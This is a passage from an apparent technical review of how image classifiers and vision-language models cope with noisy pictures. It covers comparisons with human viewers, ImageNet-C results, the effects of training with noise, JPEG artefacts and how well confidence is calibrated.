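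People are therefore no longer more accurate than neural networks, at least when they see images with uniform noise only briefly. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that people might still be more accurate if they had more time. Dodge and Karam gave people as long as they wanted, but compared them with much weaker networks.

### Different mistakes

Two viewers can have the same accuracy and still fail on different pictures. The 2021 study measures this with error consistency:

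error consistency = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Two viewers agree on a picture when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the pictures. Because high accuracy alone can produce high agreement, the formula subtracts the agreement expected by chance. The score is 0 when the errors overlap as much as chance would predict, and 1 when both viewers fail on exactly the same pictures.

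On the 12 image sets where networks had overtaken people, more accurate networks did not have higher error consistency with people. On the other five, which included sketches and silhouettes, the errors of more accurate networks were more like people's. A network can evidently outperform people on uniform noise without finding the same pictures difficult.

Training networks on noise may make them respond more like people. Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021), in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*, compared people and networks on noisy pictures of objects, some of them barely visible. Standard networks were unusually vulnerable to white noise, such as Gaussian or uniform noise, which changes every pixel independently. They did better with noise that changes neighbouring pixels together, while people showed a different pattern. After training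 on noisy pictures, the networks resembled people more closely. They could also be used to predict how much noise people could tolerate in individual pictures, and their internal activity corresponded better to brain scans.

This is compatible with the low error consistency in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues. A network could correctly rank pictures from easy to hard for people and still recognise different ones than a particular person does at a fixed noise level. The networks also differed, because Jang and colleagues trained theirs on noisy pictures, while most of those in the Geirhos study were trained on the standard ImageNet pictures. In *Noise increases the correspondence between artificial and human vision*, a commentary on Jang and colleagues' work, Thompson (2021) argues that noise is useful for testing models of the brain, because standard networks tolerate noise less well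 than people do.

*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the human answers from 2021 with a new selection of networks, and suggests that the difference in mistakes persists. The researchers sorted the distortions by how much each lowered human accuracy, and left out those so severe that people were only guessing. Convolutional networks made fairly human-like errors under moderate uniform noise, but their error consistency with people fell almost to zero under stronger noise. Networks trained on pictures together with text resembled people most consistently across all the distortions, but no network agreed with people nearly as closely as people agreed with each other.

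Xu and colleagues count EfficientNet as a vision transformer although it is a convolutional network, which makes their comparison of the two families less clear. They also write in one passage that agreement between people under uniform noise drops sharply at the harder levels, and in another that it barely changes. The human answers date from 2021, so the same limit of 200 milliseconds applies. The newest networks are from about 2022, so the study can't show whether current systems make more human-like mistakes.

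### Texture

Dodge and Karam suggest that the early networks did badly because their filters may respond to textures such as fur, which noise disrupts, while people can also use the picture as a whole. In 2017, Geirhos and colleagues proposed that networks might treat the noise as part of an object's surface, while people see it as a layer in front of the object. The vulnerability to white noise that Jang and colleagues found fits both ideas, because changing every pixel independently disturbs fine texture far more than large shapes.

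The 2021 study tested how much networks rely on texture, using pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Answering "cat" indicates reliance on shape. People chose the shape more consistently than any of the networks, including those that recognised noisy pictures better than people did. A network can therefore do well under noise without a human-like preference for shape.

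A stronger preference for shape does not seem to be enough to make a network tolerate noise either. Five of the networks in the study were versions of ResNet-50 with increasing amounts of adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures that an attack has altered. The more of this training they had, the more they relied on shape, but the worse they coped with random distortions. That result covers many kinds of distortion, including rotation, so it could differ for noise alone.

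### Lack of exposure to noise

Another explanation is that the early networks had rarely been trained on noisy pictures, while people have a lifetime of experience with rain, fog and poor light. Networks outperformed people after training on uniform noise, which supports this explanation and shows that the ResNet-50 design was capable of the task.

But the benefit of training on noise did not carry over to unfamiliar kinds. A network trained on salt-and-pepper noise performed at about chance level on uniform noise, although the two look similar to people. Geirhos and colleagues then trained networks on eight kinds of picture, leaving out either uniform or salt-and-pepper noise. Accuracy on the omitted noise was 11% to 14%, compared with about 6% for chance and over 70% for a network trained on that noise. People presumably had no practice with these exact kinds of noise either, so the exposure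 that teaches a network to handle one kind of noise does not explain why people cope with kinds they have never seen.

Training on related kinds of pictures can sometimes help a network classify noisy ones. Three networks in the 2021 study did unusually well on uniform noise after training with a method called SimCLR on pictures with random cropping, colour changes and blur. Ordinary networks trained with the same alterations did just as well, so the improvement came from the altered pictures rather than the rest of the method. The networks trained on hundreds of millions of pictures may also have benefited, since collections of that size probably include many grainy photographs.

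### Limits of the comparison

Viewing time can't explain why people did better in the earlier results, because a short limit makes the task harder for them. *CIFAR10 to Compare Visual Recognition Performance between Deep Neural Networks and Humans* (Ho-Phuoc, 2018) describes another experiment with noise and blur in which people saw each picture for only 100 milliseconds and still outperformed the networks. In their 2017 test, Geirhos and colleagues also mixed all the noise levels at random, which they suspect lowered human accuracy further. In the later results, however, the time limit may have helped the networks overtake people.

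The limited resolution of the human eye could have favoured people in the 2017 test. A picture 256 pixels wide covered three degrees of the visual field, so each pixel was about 0.7 arcminutes across (an arcminute is a sixtieth of a degree). Normal eyesight resolves details of about one arcminute. The eye would therefore have blended neighbouring pixels to some extent, weakening white noise before it reached the brain, while the networks received the noise at full strength. For example, the average of four independent random values with the same standard deviation has half that standard deviation.

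This blending would do little against noise that changes neighbouring pixels together, which may partly explain why people and standard networks differed in the experiments by Jang and colleagues. But blending is unlikely to explain the whole gap measured in 2017. Even if it halved the noise, people would still have tolerated 1.75 times as much as VGG-16 and almost three times as much as AlexNet.

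## The ImageNet-C benchmark: five noise levels, training with noise, and newer models

The experiments with people used different pictures, kinds of noise and scoring rules, so their accuracy figures for networks aren't directly comparable. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, addressed this with ImageNet-C, a collection of damaged copies of ImageNet's validation pictures. Anyone can download the files and test a network on exactly the same noise.

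### Three kinds of noise at five strengths

ImageNet-C covers 15 kinds of damage in four groups: noise, blur, weather, and digital effects such as pixelation. Each kind has five severity levels, which makes 75 damaged versions of every picture.

The noise group contains Gaussian, shot and impulse noise. Gaussian noise can appear in poor light. Shot noise arises because light reaches a camera as separate photons, whose number varies by chance. Impulse noise is a colour version of salt-and-pepper noise and can come from errors in stored or transmitted data. Hendrycks and Dietterich also supply speckle noise, which tends to change bright pixels more than dark ones. Researchers can use it to tune their methods without using the test itself.

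The benchmark's published code adds Gaussian noise to pixel values on the 0 to 1 scale and then clips the results to that range. It uses weaker noise for CIFAR-10-C, the version of the benchmark made from CIFAR-10 pictures.

| Severity | σ in ImageNet-C | Same noise on the 0 to 255 scale | Typical length before clipping, 224 × 224 colour | σ in CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 20 | 31 | 0.04 |
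| 2 | 0.12 | 31 | 47 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 46 | 70 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 66 | 101 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.38 | 97 | 147 | 0.10 |

Each step in ImageNet-C multiplies the noise's σ by about 1.5, while the last two steps in CIFAR-10-C add only 0.01 each. A graph of accuracy against severity therefore has a different shape from a graph of accuracy against σ. Severity 5 noise is nearly four times as strong in ImageNet-C as in CIFAR-10-C.

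### How the benchmark averages its scores

Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a network's error rate, the share of pictures it labels wrongly, with that of AlexNet. For each kind of damage, they compute:

corruption error = 100 × (sum of the network's five error rates) ÷ (sum of AlexNet's five error rates)

AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better. The benchmark's main measure, the mean corruption error, averages these scores over all 15 kinds of damage.

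| Network | Error on clean pictures | Gaussian noise score | Shot noise score | Impulse noise score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| VGG-11 | 31.0% | 97 | 97 | 100 |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 89 | 91 | 95 |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 87 | 88 | 91 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 80 | 82 | 83 |

VGG-11 made 29% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean pictures, but only 3% fewer under Gaussian noise and no fewer under impulse noise. ResNet-50 made 45% fewer mistakes than AlexNet on clean pictures and 20% fewer under Gaussian noise.

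Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative score, which first subtracts each network's error on clean images and so measures how much accuracy the damage removes. Averaged over all kinds of damage, ResNet-50 scored 105, slightly worse than AlexNet. They concluded that robustness in itself had barely changed between the two designs. ResNet-50's score is worse partly because a network that starts with higher accuracy loses more when severe damage brings every network's accuracy close to zero. But some later designs improved on both measures. ResNeXt-101, a larger relative of ResNet-50, had a relative score of 80.1, compared with 105 for ResNet-50, and a mean corruption error of 62.2, compared with 76.7.

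Adding up the five error rates hides how the error rate changes with severity. A network with error rates of 30%, 45%, 65%, 85% and 95% gets the same score as one that mislabels 64% of the pictures at every severity. The score also depends only on the top label, so it doesn't change when a network becomes less confident but still labels a picture correctly.

### Gains and costs of training with noise

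Ford and colleagues trained Inception v3 on ImageNet pictures with added Gaussian noise, choosing σ at random between 0 and 0.4. Its accuracy averaged 67.5% over the benchmark's five levels of Gaussian noise, compared with 40.3% for the same design trained on clean pictures. The training range included all five test levels, so the benchmark tested the model on new pictures with familiar noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the benchmark's own kinds of damage for this reason, and Ford and colleagues left Gaussian noise out of their overall score.

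The network's accuracy also rose on kinds of noise it had not trained on, from 38.7% to 67.5% on shot noise and from 38.0% to 66.4% on impulse noise. In the 2018 study by Geirhos and colleagues, by contrast, training on salt-and-pepper noise did not help with uniform noise. Training on Gaussian noise may prepare a network better for other kinds, or varying the noise's strength may have helped, but the two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

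The gains did not extend to fog or low contrast, where the noise-trained network was less accurate at every severity.

| Severity | Contrast: ordinary training | Contrast: noise training | Fog: ordinary training | Fog: noise training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68.2% | 66.5% | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| 2 | 63.4% | 60.6% | 63.8% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 53.9% | 47.6% | 59.5% | 53.8% |
| 4 | 30.7% | 17.3% | 58.1% | 51.3% |
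| 5 | 9.7% | 2.8% | 51.0% | 39.6% |

Noise training lowered the average accuracy on contrast from 45.2% to 39.0%. This average drop is uninformative because the loss was less than two points at the lowest severity and more than 13 at the fourth. The ordinary network's average is just as uninformative, since it labelled two thirds of the pictures correctly at the lowest severity and fewer than a tenth at the highest.

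The losses in accuracy were larger on CIFAR-10-C. At the most severe loss of contrast, an ordinary network labelled 85.7% of the pictures correctly, but a network trained with σ up to 0.1 labelled only 19.4% correctly. The same training raised accuracy on shot noise from 59.3% to 91.8%, and the overall average from 76.3% to 81.2%. With σ up to 0.4, accuracy on shot noise was 84.6%, and the overall average fell to 74.7%, below that of the ordinary network.

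A likely explanation is that training on noise teaches a network to ignore faint differences between pixels. That helps when the differences are noise, but fog and low contrast make the object itself faint. Ford and colleagues did not test this explanation.

Accuracy on clean images fell much less. On ImageNet, it dropped from 75.9% with ordinary training to 74.2% with training noise of σ up to 0.4 and 72.4% with σ up to 0.8.

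### Memorising noisy pictures

A network trained on noise of a given strength can still do badly on new pictures with the same noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network at a σ of 0.15 until it labelled 99.9% of the noisy training pictures correctly, but it labelled only 77.5% of noisy test pictures correctly. At a σ of 0.25, the figures were 99.4% and 62.2%.

The high training accuracy doesn't prove that enough of the object is still visible, because a network can memorise the label of a particular training picture and recognise that picture through the noise, perhaps from a patch of background. This doesn't help it classify new pictures.

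The effect of noise on the gap between training and test accuracy seems to depend on the size of the training set. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, the gap widened from 4 points at very weak noise to 37 points at a σ of 0.25. On ImageNet, which has over a million, noise did not widen the gap. It was 15.6 points for the network trained and tested on clean pictures, and 13.1 points with σ up to 0.4, where training accuracy was 78.3% and test accuracy 65.2%. The ImageNet network evidently could not memorise its noisy training pictures nearly as well as the CIFAR-10 network could.

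### How many noisy pictures a network needs

Ford and colleagues added noise to every training picture. In *The Role of Noisy Data in Improving CNN Robustness for Image Classification*, Ramírez-Agudelo, Gorea and colleagues (2026) instead varied the share of noisy pictures from 0% to 100% in nine steps. They trained ResNet-18 on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, using Gaussian noise with σ of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and repeated each experiment ten times. They tested the networks on clean pictures and on pictures with the same noise as in training.

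Adding noise to only 5% of the training pictures (2,250) made the networks much more accurate on noisy test pictures, and the improvement mostly levelled off at around 10%. Accuracy on clean pictures stayed fairly stable when σ was 0.1, but at the two higher values of σ it fell as the share of noisy training pictures grew.

The networks' accuracy on noisy pictures stayed lower with Gaussian noise at a σ of 0.5 than at the weaker settings. Salt-and-pepper noise was easier to overcome. With 20% of the pixels corrupted, a network trained only on clean pictures was about 25% accurate, while one trained with noise in 10% to 20% of its pictures was about 91% accurate. Salt-and-pepper noise at this level leaves 80% of the pixels intact, whereas Gaussian noise alters all of them.

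Ramírez-Agudelo and colleagues always tested each network on the same kind and strength of noise it had trained on. Their 10% may not be enough for a camera whose noise varies, and they did not test the networks on fog or low contrast. They also do not give the pixel scale for σ, so their "mild" noise could be weaker than noise with the same σ in CIFAR-10-C.

### Noise in memory and noise in JPEG files

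Hendrycks and Dietterich saved the ImageNet-C pictures as lightly compressed JPEG files. JPEG compression divides a picture into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of wave patterns, and rounds the strength of each pattern, usually most coarsely for the finest patterns. The noise in a published file therefore differs slightly from the noise originally added.

Ford and colleagues tested the same networks on both versions. They ran the benchmark's program on clean pictures and passed the results straight to the networks in memory, then repeated the test with the published files.

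| Inception v3 on Gaussian noise | Noise added in memory | Published JPEG files |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, average of five severities | 40.3% | 36.6% |
| Noise training, average of five severities | 67.5% | 40.3% |
| Noise training, severity 5 | 57% | 10% |

Noise training improved average accuracy by 27 points in memory but by less than four on the files. The noise-trained network lost the most accuracy at the highest severity, where it fell by 47 points. Its average over the four milder levels, calculated from the table, fell by about 22 points, from 70% to 48%.

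In one example, the network labelled a noisy picture "space shuttle" with 99% confidence when it received the picture uncompressed from memory, but labelled the compressed version "submarine" with 52% confidence. Ford and colleagues note that people find it hard to see any difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the compression to fool the network.

The network may have learned to handle specifically noise that is independent from pixel to pixel. Shot and impulse noise also have this property, which fits the network's good results on them. Compression partly removes the independence, because rounding off a wave pattern changes a whole block of pixels together. The explanation is incomplete, though, since Geirhos and colleagues' network failed to transfer from salt-and-pepper to uniform noise even though both are independent between pixels.

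Some of the difference may be unrelated to noise. On the mildest contrast change, which adds no noise, the ordinary network's accuracy fell from 68.2% in memory to 62.5% on the files. Ford and colleagues attribute the differences to compression, but different cropping or resizing of the two versions could also have contributed. A 5.7-point effect would account for only a small part of the 47-point loss.

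A published accuracy for ImageNet-C is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which version the researchers used. If one paper adds the noise in memory and another uses the files, the first paper's network could score 27 points higher even if the two networks are identical. Ford and colleagues point out that Hendrycks and Dietterich's own results came from the files, as did the results of a study on texture by Geirhos and colleagues. CIFAR-10-C avoids the problem because its creators stored the images without compression.

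A researcher who tested only on the files would also underestimate the harm of noise training, as well as its benefit. On the three mildest levels of fog and contrast, the noise-trained network was slightly more accurate than the ordinary one on the files, but less accurate on images corrupted in memory.

Adding noise in memory gives a cleaner test of a known σ, but the files are arguably closer to ordinary photography, where the sensor produces noise before the camera compresses the picture. For a noise-trained network meant for such photographs, the 10% may be a better guide to performance than the 57%.

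### Vision transformers and convolutional networks

Newer networks often tolerate noise better than those in the original benchmark, but it is hard to tell how much of this comes from their design. In *HOLE*, Athreya and Rosen (2025) compared a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10. They mainly wanted to visualise how networks group pictures internally, and they tested accuracy on only 200 pictures, 20 from each class.

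| Noise | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0% | 89.5% |
| Gaussian, σ = 0.1 | 91.5% | 63.0% |
| Uniform | 93.0% | 76.0% |
| Speckle | 94.5% | 59.0% |
| Shot | 89.5% | 10.0% |
| Salt-and-pepper, 10% of pixels | 62.0% | 10.0% |

With 200 pictures, chance could shift an accuracy of 63% by several points, but it could not plausibly explain the 28.5-point gap under Gaussian noise. ResNet-50 scored 10.0% twice, exactly what a network would score by giving every picture the same label. It may have done that, much as older networks called almost everything a bottle.

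The comparison does not isolate the effect of the transformer design, because ViT-B/16 has more than three times as many adjustable weights as ResNet-50 and was already more accurate on clean pictures. Athreya and Rosen also fine-tuned the transformer on 5,000 pictures and ResNet-50 on 15,000. Training data can matter more than design, as it did in the 2021 study by Geirhos and colleagues. In Kanamugire and Djoumessi's malaria test, ResNet-18 did better than ViT-B/16 under the strongest Gaussian noise.

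Athreya and Rosen also tested the transformer on CIFAR-10-C, this time with three different samples of pictures. Its accuracy was 95.8% on clean pictures and 88.7%, 75.2% and 68.3% at severities 1, 3 and 5 of Gaussian noise. In terms of σ, accuracy fell by about 1.8 points per 0.01 up to σ = 0.04 and by about 3.4 points per 0.01 after that. At severity 5, Gaussian noise reduced accuracy more than motion blur, fog or JPEG compression, which left accuracy between 75.8% and 81.8%.

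These results do not fit the 91.5% in the first test. CIFAR-10-C also uses a σ of 0.10 at severity 5, yet the same transformer scored 23 points lower there. Even at severity 1, where σ is only 0.04, it scored below 91.5%. Athreya and Rosen probably added the noise at a different stage in the first test. This version of the transformer normally takes pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, so CIFAR-10 pictures have to be enlarged sevenfold in each direction. If they added the noise after enlarging the pictures, each original pixel would have become a block of 49 pixels with independent noise, and averaging over the block would reduce the noise to a seventh of its strength. Adding the noise after standardisation would also weaken it. The 91.5% should therefore not be taken as the transformer's accuracy at a σ of 0.1 on the original pixels.

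In the CIFAR-10-C test, Athreya and Rosen also grouped the 200 pictures by the similarity of their features in the transformer's last layer. Clean pictures formed 33 groups, and the largest group for each class held an average of 87% of that class's pictures. At severity 5, the pictures formed 128 groups, and the largest for each class held an average of 37%. Most groups still contained pictures of only one class, which Athreya and Rosen interpret as classes shattering instead of mixing. But with 128 groups for 200 pictures, many groups must contain a single picture and therefore a single class, so this measure could understate how mixed the noisy classes are.

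### Vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a written question and produces a written answer. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, tested 11 such models from four families, with 4 to 30 billion parameters. They altered pictures in 49 ways, most at low, middle and high severity, and asked the models multiple-choice questions about the altered pictures. The main comparison covers the nine models that answered without first writing out their reasoning.

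On MMBench, a test in which the answers depend heavily on the pictures, the models answered 85% to 91% of the questions correctly with clean pictures. Turning the pictures upside down lowered accuracy by an average of 10.3 points. Only three of the 42 graded alterations lowered it more at high severity, and none of them was noise, so severe Gaussian, shot, speckle and salt-and-pepper noise must each have lowered accuracy less on average than turning the pictures upside down.

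Resampling, which recalculates a picture's pixels on a finer or coarser grid, was far more damaging. Resampling and elastic distortion, which stretches and squeezes small regions, caused losses of up to 34 points. The largest losses from resampling came at the middle and high settings. Glass blur, which moves pixels short distances to imitate frosted glass, was the most harmful alteration at the low settings and caused an average loss of 8.1 points.

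Severe noise can reduce performance less than a mild spatial change, depending on the model. The Qwen models lost an average of 5.1 points to severe shot noise, less than the 6.1 to 8.3 points each lost to its most harmful low-severity alteration. The only Gemma model lost 12.9 points to the same noise and at most 10.7 points to any low-severity alteration.

The comparison is less certain because Saxena and colleagues set the "low" and "high" severities by how damaged the pictures looked. A low setting for one alteration may therefore be stronger than it appears. Glass blur did more harm at its low setting than at its high one. The researchers suggest that noise leaves the positions of edges and shapes intact, while spatial changes disrupt the small patches into which most of these models divide a picture. This hypothesis is plausible, but they did not test it.

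A model may also lose little accuracy even if it no longer recognizes the object well, because it may be able to guess the answer from the question. To measure this, Saxena and colleagues removed the pictures. On MMBench, accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points, so Qwen's loss of 5.1 points is about a tenth of what the pictures contributed, and Gemma's loss of 12.9 points is just over a quarter. On MMMU-Pro, a harder test of academic knowledge, removing the pictures lowered accuracy by only 11.9 points. One Qwen model did slightly better on average on this test with damaged pictures than with clean ones, probably because it made little use of the pictures anyway.

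## Whether confidence falls as fast as accuracy

Someone using a classifier on new pictures can see its confidence but not its accuracy. If the two fall together as noise grows, the user can set aside the low-confidence pictures and check them by hand. If confidence falls more slowly, the user will accept more and more wrong labels without warning.

### Calibration and its error

A classifier is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, it should be right on about 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence. In this research, "confidence" nearly always means the probability the classifier gives to its top label.

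Suppose that at one noise level a classifier's mean confidence is 70% and its accuracy is 50%. It is overconfident by 20 points. Comparing two averages can hide part of the problem, so researchers sort the pictures into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all bins of (share of pictures in the bin × gap between the bin's accuracy and its mean confidence)

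Calibration error counts the gap between confidence and accuracy as positive in either direction. Suppose the classifier has a confidence of 90% on 60 of 100 noisy pictures and 40% on the other 40, for a mean of 70%. If half the labels in each group are right, the classifier is overconfident by 40 points in the first group and underconfident by 10 in the second. The calibration error is then 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28 points, but mean confidence and overall accuracy differ by only 20 points because the overconfidence and underconfidence partly cancel.

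*V-ECE* (2026) points out that calibration error does not show whether confidence is too high or too low, so an overconfident classifier and an underconfident one can have the same score. A useless classifier can also have zero calibration error. With ten equally common classes, a classifier that assigns 10% confidence to every class for every picture is right 10% of the time, so its confidence matches its accuracy.

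Few studies give both confidence and accuracy for Gaussian noise alone. Kanamugire and Djoumessi's malaria test does, if its confidences are top-label probabilities. Three of its four networks were slightly underconfident at a σ of 0.10, but all four were overconfident at 0.50, by 4 to 26 points.

### A comparison of methods in 2019

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of ways to keep a classifier's confidence in line with its accuracy on altered data. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet on ImageNet, then tested each on 80 damaged versions of its test set, one for each of 16 kinds of damage from Hendrycks and Dietterich's benchmark at each of its five severities.

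The simplest method they tested was temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax. A T above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits, which lowers confidence without changing the label. With a T of 2, for example, logits of 5, 3 and 1 for "dog", "wolf" and "fox" become 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" drops from 87% to 67%. Researchers choose the T that gives the best probabilities on a set of clean pictures kept out of training.

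Two other methods average several predictions. Dropout switches off a random selection of the network's units for each prediction, and Ovadia and colleagues averaged 128 predictions per picture. The second method, an ensemble, combined the predictions of ten networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights.

| Method | CIFAR-10: median error | CIFAR-10: upper quartile | ImageNet: median error | ImageNet: upper quartile |
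|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 12.7 points | 28.8 | 10.2 | 16.4 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.9 | 18.0 | 7.2 | 12.9 |
| Dropout | 3.4 | 17.4 | 4.3 | 10.9 |
| Ensemble of ten | 3.7 | 11.0 | 3.2 | 5.3 |

The table gives calibration errors over all the damaged versions of the images. Calibration got worse with every method as the damage became more severe. Temperature scaling was better than no recalibration, but its error rose steeply under severe damage, where the ensembles did best.

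Temperature scaling falls short because the right temperature, T, for clean pictures is usually too small for noisy ones. Take a hypothetical two-class network with 99% confidence and 95% accuracy on clean pictures. A T of about 1.6 lowers its confidence to 95%, which matches its accuracy. If noise then reduces accuracy to 60% and the original confidence to 85%, the same T lowers confidence only to 75%, still 15 points too high. The noisy pictures would need a T of about 4.3, but nobody can work that out from clean pictures.

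Ensembles become less confident on noisy pictures without needing any information about the noise. Networks with different starting weights tend to agree on clean pictures, but noise may push one towards "cat" and another towards "frog". If each is 90% confident, their average gives either animal at most 50%. To test whether ensembles did better merely because they were larger, Ovadia and colleagues doubled the number of filters in single networks, which didn't improve calibration under medium or severe damage. They also found that five networks gave most of the benefit of a larger ensemble.

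These figures combine noise with blur, fog and other damage, so they do not show how well each method would do on noise alone.

### Newer classifiers

Some later networks are underconfident on clean pictures, which affects what happens when the pictures get worse. In *Beyond Overconfidence*, Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) compared three older designs with three newer ones: ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, and two transformers, BEiT and EVA. The newer networks were first trained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 classes, then on the usual 1,000. On clean pictures, ConvNeXt was 86.2% accurate with a calibration error of 9.4 points, so its mean confidence was presumably around 77%. An older vision transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its calibration error was only 3.8 points.

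Hekler and colleagues then tested the networks on 19 kinds of image damage from ImageNet-C. Confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. This worsened the older networks' overconfidence but offset the newer ones' underconfidence, so the newer networks' calibration error fell as severity rose. Their lower calibration error on damaged pictures is therefore partly a coincidence of two opposite errors, and it doesn't mean that these networks recognise damage and adjust to it.

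Temperature scaling can worsen calibration on damaged pictures if the network is underconfident on clean ones. Correcting that underconfidence requires a T below 1, which also raises confidence on damaged pictures, where it is already high enough. For EVA, temperature scaling increased the calibration error by 1.8 points at severity 4 and 3.4 points at severity 5.

The pattern did not hold when Hekler and colleagues retrained the networks on photographs of skin lesions. Calibration error then rose with the error rate in all the designs they tested, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. They suspect that the good results on ImageNet-C came from training on huge numbers of similar pictures rather than from the designs, but they did not test the possible causes separately.

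Severe overconfidence still appears in recent results. Chakraborty, Fillioux and colleagues (2026), in *Quantile-Adaptive Temperature Scaling for Confidence Calibration*, tested ViT-B/16 on damaged pictures from CIFAR-100, a collection like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes.

| Pictures | No correction | Temperature scaling | Rank-based temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10.8 points | 9.4 | 2.3 |
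| Severity 1 | 15.7 | 13.9 | 3.4 |
| Severity 3 | 22.6 | 19.9 | 5.4 |
| Severity 5 | 33.0 | 29.3 | 9.9 |

Ordinary temperature scaling barely helped here even on clean pictures, so damage was not its only problem. The last column is Chakraborty and colleagues' own method, which gives each picture its own temperature:

T = a × (1 − q) + b

Here q is the share of clean reference pictures whose confidence was no higher than this picture's, and a and b are positive numbers fitted on clean data. Chakraborty and colleagues attribute the result to the ranking of pictures by confidence, which they expect to change little when pictures are damaged. A simpler reason may be that when noise lowers a picture's confidence, q falls and T rises, which lowers the confidence further. The method can do little to lower confidence when the network mislabels a noisy picture with near-certainty, because q is then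 close to 1.

Ensembles still improve calibration for some current networks. In *Controllable Diversity in Normalization-Based Implicit Ensembles via Softmax-Temperature Modulation* (2026), the calibration error of a single ViT-B/16 on ImageNet-C grew from 4% to 10% as the corruption became more severe, while that of an ensemble of four stayed at about 1% to 2%. But on corrupted CIFAR-100 images, ensembles of a convolutional network trained from scratch had calibration errors above 16%. The networks in an ensemble can evidently give the same wrong label, and averaging their outputs does not help in those cases.

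### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian neural network estimates uncertainty by learning a probability distribution over its weights. To make each prediction, it draws many sets of weights from that distribution and averages the results. Rawat, Wistuba and Nicolae (2017), in *Adversarial Phenomenon in the Eyes of Bayesian Deep Learning*, trained four kinds of Bayesian network on MNIST digits and used 100 draws per picture.

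One of their measures of uncertainty is based on entropy, which is high when probability is spread over many classes and zero when one class has all of it:

model uncertainty = entropy of the averaged prediction − average entropy of the individual predictions

If one draw assigns 100% to "3" and another assigns 100% to "8", each has an entropy of zero, but their average is an even split with an entropy of one bit. The model uncertainty is therefore one bit. If both draws are evenly split between "3" and "8", the entropy of their average equals their average entropy, so the model uncertainty is zero. Model uncertainty therefore measures disagreement between draws and excludes doubt that they share.

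Rawat and colleagues added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to the MNIST test digits. Accuracy fell gradually at first, then markedly from a σ of about 0.5, by which point the noise was easy to see. Uncertainty rose with the noise, as it should, but they did not measure calibration error, and they warn that the probabilities may not be well calibrated. One of the four networks was also highly confident about images of random pixels with the same average and spread as the digits.

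Good results on MNIST may not carry over to photographs. Ovadia and colleagues tested variational inference, a common way to train Bayesian networks, on rotated and shifted MNIST digits. It handled large changes best, although it was the least accurate method on unaltered digits. They found it difficult to get working on ImageNet.

### Replacing softmax confidence

Softmax confidence can rise for reasons unrelated to the object in the picture. *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling* gives brightness as an example. Multiplying every pixel value by a constant above 1 tends to enlarge all the logits and therefore the differences between them. When one ImageNet photograph's pixel values were multiplied by 0.7, VGG-16's confidence in its prediction was 88%, compared with 92% for the original and 97% when they were multiplied by 1.3. The paper's proof covers only this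 kind of scaling, so it does not explain why confidence can stay high under random noise.

It proposes instead to record the logits of the training pictures and fit a normal distribution to those of each class. The method then computes how well a new picture's logits fit each class and turns the results into probabilities with Bayes' rule. The label still comes from the largest logit. A picture whose logits are unusual for every class should get low confidence. However, Bayes' rule only compares the classes with one another, so a picture far from all of them could still get high confidence.

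As Gaussian noise increased, the new measure fell steadily on both MNIST (σ up to 1) and ImageNet (σ up to 100 on the 0 to 255 scale, or about 0.39 on a 0 to 1 scale), but softmax confidence did not. With blur, neither measure fell steadily on ImageNet. The experiment did not compare the drop in either measure with the drop in accuracy, so the new measure could be falling too fast or too slowly.

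### Confidence in words

There are two ways to measure a vision-language model's confidence. A user can ask the model for a percentage along with its answer, or a program can read the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens (words or pieces of words) in its answer. Companies often keep these token probabilities private, which leaves only the stated percentage.

Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025), in *Know What You do Not Know*, asked GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus, models from 2023 and 2024, to state their confidence as a percentage. The test had 36 easy questions about pictures, 29 deliberately hard ones and 13 counting tasks. The researchers used each picture clean and at five severities each of Gaussian noise, defocus blur and JPEG compression, and checked more than 3,700 answers by hand.

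On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every severity. Accuracy fell as severity increased, while stated confidence stayed fairly stable, mostly between 80% and 100%. Gaussian noise clearly increased the calibration error, most of all for Claude, but blur and compression had very little effect. On the hard questions, blur and compression increased the error too. There were so few questions that a few answers could change any single result, so the general trend is more reliable than the differences between the models.

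GPT-4V's responses to one photograph of a sheep show that stated confidence can stay high after noise makes the answers wrong. In the clean picture, it correctly identified the tag on the sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At the second noise level it wrongly reported nothing unusual, still with 95% confidence, and at the third it gave the same answer with 100%. At the fourth it reported a blue blanket with 90% confidence. It declined to answer only at the strongest level, where its stated confidence fell to 30%.

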